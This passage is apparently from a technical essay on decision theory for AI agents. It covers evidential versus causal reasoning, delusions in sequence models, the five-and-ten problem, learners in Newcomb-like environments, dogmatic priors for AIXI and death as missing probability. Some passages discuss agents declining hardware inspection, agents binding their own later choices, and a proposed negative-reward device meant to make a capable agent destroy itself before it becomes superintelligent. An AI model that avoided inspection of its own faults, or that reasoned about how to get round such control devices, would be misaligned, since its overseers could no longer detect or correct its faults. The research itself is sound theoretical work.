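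The policy-evidential rule goes further and treats everything the agent plans to do as evidence about its present state. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. An action-evidential agent sees the doctor and then refuses to pet any kitten it meets. A policy-evidential agent reasons from the start that it would not pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. Similarly, an agent that plans never to take B could count this plan as evidence that its hardware is sound and decline an inspection. Everitt and colleagues also prove that, in causal theory, setting the whole future policy from outside gives the same forecast of the next percept as setting only the next action, so causal theory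 has only one sequential version.

The causal estimate depends on which uncertainties the designer includes in the hidden state. If the designer leaves out malfunctions and treats the occasional −100 as random variation in B's payoff, there is only one possible hidden state. The causal and action-evidential formulas then give the same result, so the causal agent also values B at about 0. According to Everitt and colleagues, there is not yet a general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state. The designer can't use the record of actions and payoffs to choose between the two models, because both fit it equally well.

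### Delusions in sequence models

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) found the same confusion in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence. Large language models are the best-known kind. A sequence model trained on records of an expert at work can predict the expert's next action, so it can be made to act by sampling from its predictions.

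Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so in every record the box that the expert opens contains the prize. The model has no such knowledge. It picks a box at random, adds the choice to its history as if the expert had made it, and becomes certain that this box contains the prize:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

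Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. It arises because the prize's location is a confounder, a hidden cause that influenced both the expert's actions and the results. The model's own choice has no connection with the location, so it is not evidence of where the prize is.

A longer example shows that actual observations may not correct the error. One of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75, and the others pay out with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model plays machine 3. If it treats this as the expert's action, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds fall by a factor of 3, so they are still twice what they were before the play.

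In one of three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its own actions as evidence played an inferior machine 19 times and won 5 times. In another run it settled mainly on a different inferior machine, and in the third it happened to find the best one. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines and had settled on the best one by the end of each of its three runs. Three runs of each kind are too few to measure the difference, but they illustrate it, and the arithmetic explains it.

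The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions and only its percepts as evidence. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies this rule to a universal joint prior, whose hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted the percept and ignores how well they predicted the action, so the weights don't change until a percept arrives. AIXI follows this rule automatically because its prior is over environments, but an agent with a joint prior follows it only if the designer builds it in.

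The causal agent of Everitt and colleagues does not fully follow Ortega's rule. It treats the action it is considering as an intervention, but it still uses its past actions as evidence about the hidden state through $P(s \mid h)$. After taking B, this agent raises the probability of a malfunction from 1/10,000 to 1/11 before it plans its next step. That update is reasonable if a fault may have forced the action, but not if the agent chose B by deliberation or by a random draw. Ortega's rule fits actions that the agent chose. If the agent chose A and its body carried out B, then B is evidence about the hardware, and the agent should treat it as a percept. To apply the rule correctly, an agent needs a record of both what it chose and what it did.

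Learning the right estimates from other people's behaviour is even harder. Ortega and colleagues describe a training method in which the model acts while an expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals at each step what the best action would have been. This teaches the model to treat its past actions as interventions. With only a fixed set of recordings, the method fails as soon as the model's choice differs from the expert's, because the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a situation with different hidden facts. This difficulty would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of actions and observations, so it is separate from the problem of poor coverage in offline reinforcement learning.

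### The evidential reply

Defenders of evidential reasoning can answer that the agent in these examples conditions on too little information. They argue that B is evidence about the hardware if sound and faulty hardware lead to B at different rates, and that the agent should combine this evidence with everything else it knows. Suppose a self-test before each step detects 99 per cent of malfunctions and never gives a false alarm. When the test finds no fault, malfunctions cause B only once in a million steps, while random trials still cause it about once in 1,000. The share $p$ falls to about 1/1,001, and the evidential estimate for B rises to 9.9, almost the causal figure.

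Ortega and colleagues confirm the reply in the limiting case where the agent observes the confounder. Conditioning on an action then gives the same forecast as intervening to set it. They expect delusions to matter little in many practical domains, because the observations are often rich enough to reveal the hidden facts. Philosophers make a related argument, the tickle defence, about cases like that of the kitten. If the parasite works by producing an urge to pet cats, an agent that already knows whether it feels the urge learns nothing more about the parasite from petting one.

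The reply depends on what the agent can observe about itself and on what its record contains. A self-test that misses most malfunctions leaves most of the bias in place. If the agent has taken B only during malfunctions, its record has no examples of B with working hardware, so it has no outcomes to average when it conditions on a clean test.

In other cases, removing the correlation would be a mistake. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Causal theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in them. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, and agents that follow it usually leave with a million. With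 these sums, it recommends this whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt and colleagues consider such situations fairly common, for example when employers judge whether employees are trustworthy. They expect predictions to be even more accurate for AI systems whose source code others can read.

The correlation between B and malfunctions would largely disappear if the agent decided to take B regularly, because the decision would not damage any hardware. The correlation in Newcomb's problem would persist, because the predictor responds to the way the agent decides. To estimate an untried action's value well, an agent has to know which kind of correlation it faces, but a record of past actions and payoffs may look the same in both cases.

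Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility they obtain. By that standard, the causal theory does worse in Newcomb's problem and the evidential theories do worse in the parasite problem, so Everitt and colleagues accept neither approach as final. Many philosophers reject the standard and regard taking both boxes as rational even though it leaves the agent poorer. In a 2009 survey that the paper cites, 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

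In two variations of Newcomb's problem, an agent can gather information or change itself before choosing. In the first, it may look into the closed box, but an evidential agent refuses because it knows it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. In the second, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs, takes one box and ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000, while the evidential agent has no use for the contract. A causal agent may therefore pay for an action that, like action R, changes its own later choices.

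### Actions of probability zero

Evidential estimates break down entirely if the agent is certain that it will not take B. The probability of a percept given B is

$$P(e \mid B) = \frac{P(e \text{ and } B)}{P(B)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which has no defined value. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability in every hidden state, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic. The causal formula does not divide by the probability of B, but it needs a value for $P(e \mid s,h,B)$, and a record without B cannot supply one.

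An agent that reasons by logical proof has a different problem, because in logic a statement such as "if I take B, I get 0" is true whenever the agent does not take B. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In the running example, this means A pays 5 and B pays 10. The agent knows the payoff rule and its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take A, I get $x$, and if I take B, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes A. Otherwise it takes B.

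If the agent searches long enough, it always takes A, although one would expect it to take B. Let $S$ be the statement "if I take A, I get 5, and if I take B, I get 0". Suppose $S$ has a proof. The agent will eventually find it and take A. The first half of $S$ is then true because A pays 5, and the second half is true because the agent does not take B. So if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true, and the agent can prove this implication by examining its own code. The logician Martin Löb proved that any system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$ itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of $S$ and takes A.

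The government that wrongly feared low inflation kept its belief because it never saw evidence against it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem is in a worse position, because accepting $S$ makes $S$ true, and further thought only confirms the proof. People also have odd beliefs about choices they would never make. Someone about to take the ten dollars might think they would have to be blind to take the five, but this belief is harmless because it favours the better choice.

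Small changes to the set-up do not reliably help. If the agent instead searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first informative one, it takes B in this simple case. But if the payoff rule is harder to analyse, the spurious proof may be the shortest. An agent that is only 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can still fail, because the same proof may work for the case in which it does face it.

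Another proposal is the chicken rule, under which an agent that proves it will take some action does something else. There can then be no sound proof that the agent will avoid B, and Garrabrant expects such an agent, given enough time, to prove the true payoffs of both actions. He also warns that a practical program that searches for proofs in a haphazard order might miss the proof of "I take A" but find one of "I take A and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule would not apply to the longer statement, so the agent could use that statement to complete the circular argument.

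### Where learners settle in Newcomb-like environments

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what ordinary learning algorithms do when payoffs depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. In one example, a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so the experiment may favour careful driving. Once such cars are common and people know that they always drive carefully, some drivers will cut them off. The objection about the security guard also applies to the car, because its trials measure only the results of careful driving when nobody expects it.

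Their version of Newcomb's problem fits the running example. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent's policy takes B, and let the environment respond to $x$. B corresponds to taking one box and A to taking both. The expected payoffs are $10x$ for B and $10x + 5$ for A.

| The agent's policy | A pays | B pays | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| half A, half B | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
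| always B | 15 | 10 | 10 |

In every row, A's reward is 5 higher than B's, yet the best policy is to take B every time. An agent that usually takes A gets almost no reward on the rare occasions when it tries B. These observations are accurate, but they do not reveal that a habit of taking B would earn twice as much reward as the present one.

Bell and colleagues prove that this outcome is typical of value-based learners, which estimate a value for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning and SARSA both belong to this class. Suppose that the agent keeps trying every action, that the payoffs change continuously with the policy, and that the learning rates are suitable. If the policy converges at all, it converges to one that is ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is at least as good as every alternative, given that the agent follows this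 policy. In symbols, a policy $\pi$ is ratifiable in state $s$ if

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q_\pi(a \mid s) = \max_b q_\pi(b \mid s)$$

where $q_\pi$ is the true value of an action for an agent with that policy. In the table, only the policy of always taking A passes the test, so the learner cannot converge to the best policy.

An agent that stops exploring faces a weaker requirement. The actions it still takes must be equally good, but the ones it has abandoned can be better than these. Every policy that always takes the same action meets this requirement, including always taking B. In this environment, an agent that stopped exploring early might therefore keep the better habit of always taking B, which further trials of A would have weakened.

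Every environment with continuous payoffs has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may not be able to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits in the city where he expects to find the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo at even odds. An agent that always favours the action with the highest estimate, apart from rare random trials, never chooses between the cities at even odds, so it cannot converge. Softmax agents shift their probabilities more smoothly as the estimates change. In simulations of a variant of the problem, they reached the ratifiable policy if the randomness in their choices declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed an environment with three actions in which these agents almost surely never converge. Whenever their policy comes close to the ratifiable one, learning tends to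 push it away.

Even if the policy does not settle, the long-run frequencies of the actions may still settle. For problems with a single state, Bell and colleagues prove that any actions the agent keeps taking a fixed share of the time must have equal payoffs when each is the agent's sole habit. Another result covers actions that the agent keeps trying but whose share of all choices falls to zero. If most of those trials happen while the agent is following one of its main habits, the action declines either because it is worse than the main habits when it is itself the habit, or only because it looks no better than they do in trials made under one of them. In the table, B declines for the second reason.

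Even the frequencies probably do not always settle. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. In five runs, the agent cycled between the three moves, and each cycle took longer than the one before. They conjecture that the cycling never ends but have not proved it.

These results apply to agents that assign values to single actions. Other researchers have found that learners that assign values to whole policies come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider. In the table, that policy is to always take B. Bell and colleagues see promise in methods that learn expected payoff as a function of the policy, but leave open how practical these methods are. To observe that always taking B yields 10, such a learner would also have to keep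 taking B long enough for the environment to respond, and until then it would receive less than the 5 it gets from A.

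## What a universal prior over environments assumes about untried actions

If an agent has never taken B, its estimate of B's value comes largely from its prior. AIXI's universal prior depends on the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure program length, and some choices make AIXI avoid B forever.

### Why the reference machine matters little for prediction

A universal machine can run any other machine's programs if it first receives a translator. If the translator from machine $U$ to machine $V$ takes $c$ bits, then

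$$K_V(\nu) \le K_U(\nu) + c$$

for every environment $\nu$. With short translators in both directions, a change of machine can multiply or divide a prior weight only by a limited factor.

For a passive predictor, the effect of this factor fades as data accumulate. A weather-forecasting program receives tomorrow's weather data whatever it predicted, so each mistake reduces the weight of the hypotheses that were wrong. For a deterministic, computable binary sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Leike and Hutter note that using a different universal machine changes this number only by a constant.

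The choice of machine matters for short sequences. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any short sequence and any continuation, some machine makes the predictor expect that continuation. It proposes putting existing knowledge in front of the sequence. If the predictor's input begins with all of science, even a short new sequence comes at the end of a very long one, and the choice of machine hardly matters.

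An agent's prior influences which actions it takes, and so which data it gets. If the agent keeps taking action A and never tries action B, its existing knowledge helps it estimate B's value only if that knowledge distinguishes between hypotheses about B. Some hypotheses are built so that nothing the agent observes while taking A can distinguish between them.

### When B may be a trap

Suppose that B pays 10 for ever with probability $p$ and otherwise leads to 0 for ever. The value of B is

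$$Q(B) = p \times 10 + (1-p) \times 0 = 10p$$

Since A is worth 5, B is worth trying only if $p$ exceeds 1/2. This threshold does not depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, because the trap lasts exactly as long as the benefit would.

If the agent can instead return to A after a disappointing trial, the value of trying B is $10p + 5\gamma(1-p)$, which exceeds 5 when $p$ is greater than $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$.

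| Discount factor | Smallest $p$ that justifies a trial if the agent can return to A | Smallest $p$ if failure is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.5 |

An agent with $p$ at 0.4 therefore takes A for ever if it believes that failure is a trap, and $p$ stays at 0.4.

One objection is that experience would soon refute such a belief. Suppose the trap hypothesis is "A pays exactly 5 every time, and anything else leads to 0 forever". If A pays 4 even once, or the agent's camera shows something the hypothesis ruled out, the hypothesis drops to zero weight and the agent is free to try B. In a complicated world, this would happen almost at once.

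The objection fails against a hypothesis that copies an ordinary universal prior while the agent takes A, but predicts 0 forever once the agent does anything else. The copying covers every prediction, including those about camera images and irregular payoffs. As long as the agent keeps taking A, the hypothesis and the prior assign the same probability to everything it observes, so their relative weights never change. This is true even if the agent sees a film of other agents using B safely.

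### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove a general theorem. They start with any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any small positive number $\varepsilon$, with rewards between 0 and 1. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives reward 0 for ever after the first departure. Then they combine the two:

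$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The weights sum to less than 1, which the theory allows. The new mixture $\xi'$ still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so an agent that maximises expected reward under it is an AIXI agent. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior because it makes the agent hold to $\pi$ as if it were a dogma.

Their theorem covers every history $h$ that is consistent with $\pi$ and satisfies

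$$V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$$

After each such history, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one under $\xi'$. The proof compares two values. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the trap environment $\nu$ keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total weight and the ordinary mixture keeps $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ is worth at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, since $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree about it. Any other action earns nothing in the trap environment and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so

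$$\text{value of departing} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;<\; \varepsilon$$

In the example, let 10 be the highest possible reward, so that A's reward of 5 becomes 0.5 on the theorem's scale. Let $\pi$ be the policy of always taking A, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. The trap environment then has about 99 per cent of the weight, and any departure from $\pi$ is worth less than 0.1 on the example's scale. The agent would keep taking A even if its reward were only 0.11. At A's actual reward of 5, a trap with a little more than half the weight would be enough to keep the agent taking A, as in the calculation with $p$.

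The condition holds while the ordinary mixture forecasts a value above $\varepsilon$ for $\pi$. Forecasts for a policy that the agent follows converge to the truth, so a policy that keeps yielding clearly more than $\varepsilon$ will continue to meet the condition. If the forecast falls below $\varepsilon$, the agent has little to lose and may depart from $\pi$. An operator could try to make the agent abandon $\pi$ by withholding all reward for A, but if $\varepsilon$ is very small, a few accidental rewards might keep the forecast above it.

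A dogmatic prior can thus keep AIXI playing any slot machine that pays something on average, or stuck in any loop of states with some reward. Leike and Hutter consider a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the policy $\pi$ gets every third bit right, AIXI does no better, although random guessing would get about half of them right.

Other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if the designer can choose their prior weights freely. Leike and Hutter name one notable exception, which has two requirements. First, every possible environment must be an ergodic Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant and no mistake is permanent. Second, the agent must look further and further ahead as it ages. The reward lost by trying everything then becomes small compared with the future reward the agent takes into account. A fixed discount factor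 such as 0.9 does not meet the second requirement.

Leike and Hutter construct another bad prior, the indifference prior, for agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. Its machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a list of switches. With two actions, a 1 swaps A and B at that step, and a 0 leaves them alone. All lists have equal weight, so A and B are equally likely to reach the environment whichever one the agent chooses. The two actions therefore have the same value at every step, whatever the agent has observed, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This prior is more artificial than the dogmatic prior because every program on its machine is longer than $m$ bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

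### What is left of AIXI's optimality

The dogmatic prior undermines a well-known definition of intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure a policy's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi$$

where the values are those at the start, before any history. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same prior.

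Leike and Hutter prove that some priors make AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any given margin, some computable policy scores within that margin of the lowest score. It can store the worst policy's first thousand or million moves in a table, enough that discounting makes the remaining moves negligible. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow this computable policy for long enough to get almost the same score.

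Changing the measure instead of the agent has a similar effect. Suppose AIXI's first action is A, and the measure gives 99.9 per cent of its weight to an environment where starting with A leads to reward 0 for ever and starting with any other action leads to reward 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable prior, even a policy of doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

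Pareto optimality does not depend on the prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it when the class of environments contains all computable ones.

To dominate the policy "always A", the policy "always B" would have to do at least as well in every environment. But one computable environment gives a reward of 10 forever to an agent that starts with A and 0 forever to any other. The same method shows that no policy dominates another. Leike and Hutter find the first history after which two policies differ. They then construct an environment that reproduces this history, rewards the agent forever for taking one policy's next action, and punishes it for taking the other's. These environments need only finitely many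 states, so the problem also arises in much smaller classes of environments.

In recent work, Meulemans and colleagues still cite the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how a universal prior can keep AIXI from converging to optimal behaviour.

### Death as missing probability

Universal priors also contain something like a trap that nobody has to build in. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept can therefore sum to less than 1. The shortfall after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is

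$$L_\xi(h,a) = 1 - \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)$$

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret this missing probability as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, because an agent that receives no further percepts takes no further actions. They prove that every policy has the same value as it would if this were instead the probability of entering a permanent state with reward 0, so death is equivalent to a trap for an agent that maximises reward.

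Surviving makes the agent more confident that A is safe, even if it is not. Suppose each use of A carries a 1 per cent risk of death. The agent compares this risky environment with a safe one that gives the same relative probabilities to the percepts but never kills the agent. Each time the agent survives, the odds of the risky environment against the safe one are multiplied by 0.99. After a thousand steps they have fallen by a factor of about 23,000. Only about one agent in 23,000 survives that long in the risky environment, and it has no evidence of the risk, because only its own death could count in favour of that environment.

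Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death along its actual history tends to zero, whatever the true risk. The theorem that forecasts for the agent's own policy converge to the truth does not rule this out, because it concerns histories that continue forever. Under a constant risk of death, such histories have probability zero.

An agent's estimate of the probability of death can stay high for actions it avoids. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and a second amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never takes the second action, so it keeps its initial estimate of what that action would do. The estimate is correct here, but if the action were harmless and the agent had started with the same belief, it would have the same history and the same estimate. An agent can thus become almost certain that it will live for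 ever while remaining almost certain that the second action would kill it.

Because death is equivalent to a reward of 0, shifting the reward scale can change the best policy: the other rewards move, but the value of death stays at 0. Suppose that A gives a reward of 5, and that B either gives 10 for ever or kills the agent. If a designer subtracts 10 from every reward, A gives −5 and B is worth 0 whether it works or kills the agent. The agent then prefers B whatever the probability of death.

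Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative and an action certain to kill it is available, the agent takes that action. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

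### Death or ignorance

The missing probability may mean that a hypothesis has nothing more to predict, rather than that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider this reading as natural as the death interpretation, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. On their reading, the agent has a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability to possible continuations in a different way.

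The agent then needs a rule for choosing under ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities are not additive. For these mixtures, it equals the lowest expected utility over the whole set, so the agent assumes the worst continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, which is the same result as if the agent died.

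If the lowest reward is above 0, the agent's choice can depend on whether the missing probability is read as death or as ignorance. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time. A perilous action gives 2, but each use has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weight of rewards halves at every step. Always taking the safe action has a value of 1. Always taking the perilous one has a value of 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance and every possible reward is either 1 or 2, the worst continuation gives 1 at every step from then on, so the perilous policy has a value of 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

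Another option is normalisation, which excludes hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if the agent's mixture after B gives a probability of 0.4 to a payoff of 10 for ever and leaves 0.6 unassigned, normalisation raises the 0.4 to 1.

| Treatment of the missing 0.6 | Value of B when A is worth 5 | Value of B after subtracting 10, when A is worth −5 |
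|---|---|---|
| Death | 4: keep A | 0: take B |
| Ignorance, worst case | 4: keep A | −6: keep A |
| Normalisation | 10: take B | 0: take B |

The worst-case rule removes the odd effect of shifting rewards, because the value of the worst continuation shifts with the others. A program can also approximate the resulting values from below, which is not generally possible under the death reading once rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter grant that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they leave open whether a well-founded form of normalisation would be better.

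### The defence of simplicity

Defenders of universal priors can reply that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. On an ordinary machine, a program that applies one rule to A and B alike should be shorter than a program with an added clause that turns B into a trap. Suppose that the plain program predicts 6 from B and that the trap clause takes $k$ extra bits. If these are the only two candidates, B is worth

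$$\frac{6}{1+2^{-k}}$$

If the clause that adds the trap takes 10 extra bits, the expected value of B is 5.99 and the agent tries B. With 3 bits the value is 5.33, which is still enough, but with 2 bits it is 4.8 and the agent stays with A. A simplicity prior can therefore lead the agent to try B despite the trap hypothesis if the clause is even moderately long.

The real calculation has to include every variant. In one program the first use of B triggers the trap, in another the tenth use does, and in another the agent must take B twice in a row. Other programs turn B into a jackpot, and these should be about as long, since they only replace "0 for ever" with "10 for ever". Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric universal prior, under which a policy of random actions scores exactly 1/2. If symmetry means that swapping high and low rewards leaves every weight unchanged, each trap has a jackpot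 of equal weight. In the example, A's payoff of 5 is the middle of the scale, so the record would fit each trap and its matching jackpot equally well. Among these extreme hypotheses $p$ would then be 1/2, exactly at the threshold, and the less extreme hypotheses would determine whether the agent prefers B to A.

Missing probability upsets this balance if the agent treats it as death. With rewards from 0 to 10, a program that stops after action B counts as giving 0 for ever, while stopping never counts as giving 10. This lowers the estimated value of both actions. The effect fades for A as the agent takes it and survives, but can stay at its initial strength for B, which the agent has not tried. So even a prior that treats high and low rewards alike may be biased against untried actions.

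Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to turn this judgement into a rule. One proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from some reference machine. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, a program written for the ordinary machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. A translator in the other direction has to specify the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, but this need not take many bits if the policy is as simple as always taking A. The rule might therefore admit the dogmatic machine, and it would not explain why the reference machine itself is natural.

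In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He let universal machines simulate one another, with shorter translators making a simulation more probable, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* does not resolve the problem either, because defining a natural machine means defining a natural way of encoding things, and researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of either one.

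The defence is plausible for ordinary programming languages, which nobody designed to give traps short descriptions. A proof would have to bound the total weight of all the programs that match the record about A but wrongly predict disaster after B. The error bounds for passive prediction do not provide such a bound, because they limit only mistakes about data that arrive. Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out any such bound that holds for every universal machine, so a proof would have to use some property that ordinary machines have and dogmatic ones lack.

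## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and do not explain where the actions come from. But an agent that runs on a physical computer is part of the world it learns about, and a good enough physical theory would predict its actions too. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), Paul Christiano argues that an AIXI-like agent that found such a theory could no longer sensibly estimate what its actions achieve.

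### Three models of one history

Christiano imagines a program that approximates AIXI, running on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire carries percepts into the box and another carries actions out. The agent has discovered a short description of the physical laws and the starting state of the universe, and it can build several models on this description.

| Model | Effect of the agent's outputs | Extra length compared with Model 2 |
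|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | They set the signal on the output wire | about 10,000 bits |
| Model 2 | None, because physics determines the signal | none |
| Model 3 | None, except that the output 0011011000111010100 brings a large reward | say, 100 bits |

Model 1 is long because it has to locate the output wire in the physical description and replace the signal there with the agent's output. Christiano considers 10,000 bits an optimistic figure for this. Model 2 needs no replacement, since a simulation of the universe includes the agent's computer and so produces the right signal anyway. (The figure for Model 3 is only an illustration.)

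Until the agent outputs the special string, all three models fit its history perfectly. They differ only about what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, and the agent's choice depends on exactly that. If $w_i$ is the weight of Model $i$ and $Q_i$ the value of an action under it, then

$$Q(B) - Q(A) = \sum_i w_i\,\left[\,Q_i(B) - Q_i(A)\,\right]$$

Under Model 2, A and B have the same value, so the model adds nothing to the difference between them, however large its weight. If Models 1 and 2 were the only candidates, the choice would therefore depend only on Model 1, and the agent would behave sensibly, even though Model 1 starts out $2^{10{,}000}$ times less probable than Model 2.

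Model 3 prevents this because it is 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1, so its prediction of a reward outweighs anything Model 1 implies about A and B. The agent outputs the string, receives no special reward, discards Model 3 and moves on to a Model 4 with a different string. There are 524,288 strings of that length alone. Christiano does not expect exactly this behaviour, because many other strange models would also influence the agent's choices, but he expects the behaviour to be arbitrary.

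One commenter on the essay objects that for every model that rewards a string, an equally long one punishes it, so the two cancel. Christiano had allowed for this possibility but thought it extremely unlikely. Model 1 would determine the choice only if the cancellation were exact to about one part in $2^{9{,}900}$. A prior built to be perfectly symmetric could achieve that, but there is no reason to expect an ordinary reference machine to do so.

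Another commenter replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive the agent's actions as input, so the prior doesn't count those actions toward a hypothesis's length. Suppose the output wire leads to a repeater that sends every output back. "The inputs repeat the outputs" is a short program, while a program that ignores the outputs has to generate the same signals in some other way. Random choices have a similar effect. If the agent flips coins that the physical theory cannot predict, and the results show up in its percepts, each flip halves Model 2's weight and leaves Model 1's unchanged, so Model 1 has caught up after 10,000 flips.

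The reply doesn't fully answer Christiano, because in his set-up the agent's outputs follow from physics without adding to Model 2's length, which makes Model 2 shorter even under AIXI's prior. But it shows how much his argument depends on that assumption. The commenter concludes that the argument applies mainly to agents whose actions can be corrupted and to agents with a joint prior. Under a joint prior, Model 1 must also describe how the agent chooses its actions, whereas Model 2 gets actions and percepts from the same laws.

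An approximation to AIXI might avoid the problem because it cannot simulate a universe that contains itself. It can check Model 1 against nearly every signal on the output wire, but Model 2 against only a few, so Model 2 leaves more of the data unexplained. Christiano thinks relying on an agent's failure to realise something is fragile. If the agent can observe its own hardware, or knows that an algorithm produces its outputs, it will probably return to Model 2.

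### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study what happens when AIXI gets a joint prior. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. When it considers an action $a$, it first updates the weight of each joint hypothesis $\lambda$ as if it had already observed itself taking that action:

$$w(\lambda \mid h,a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\xi_U(a \mid h)}$$

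Here $\xi_U$ is the mixture of all joint hypotheses. The agent then predicts the next percept with the updated weights, which is a form of evidential reasoning.

Suppose that A gives a reward of 5 under both of an agent's hypotheses. Under the first, which has a weight of 0.9, the agent takes B once in a hundred steps and B gives a reward of 10. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.1, the agent takes B half the time and B gives 0. If the agent did not update on its own choice of B, it would expect a reward of 9 from B. The update changes the weights to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 before normalization, so the expected reward from B is only about 1.5 and the agent takes A.

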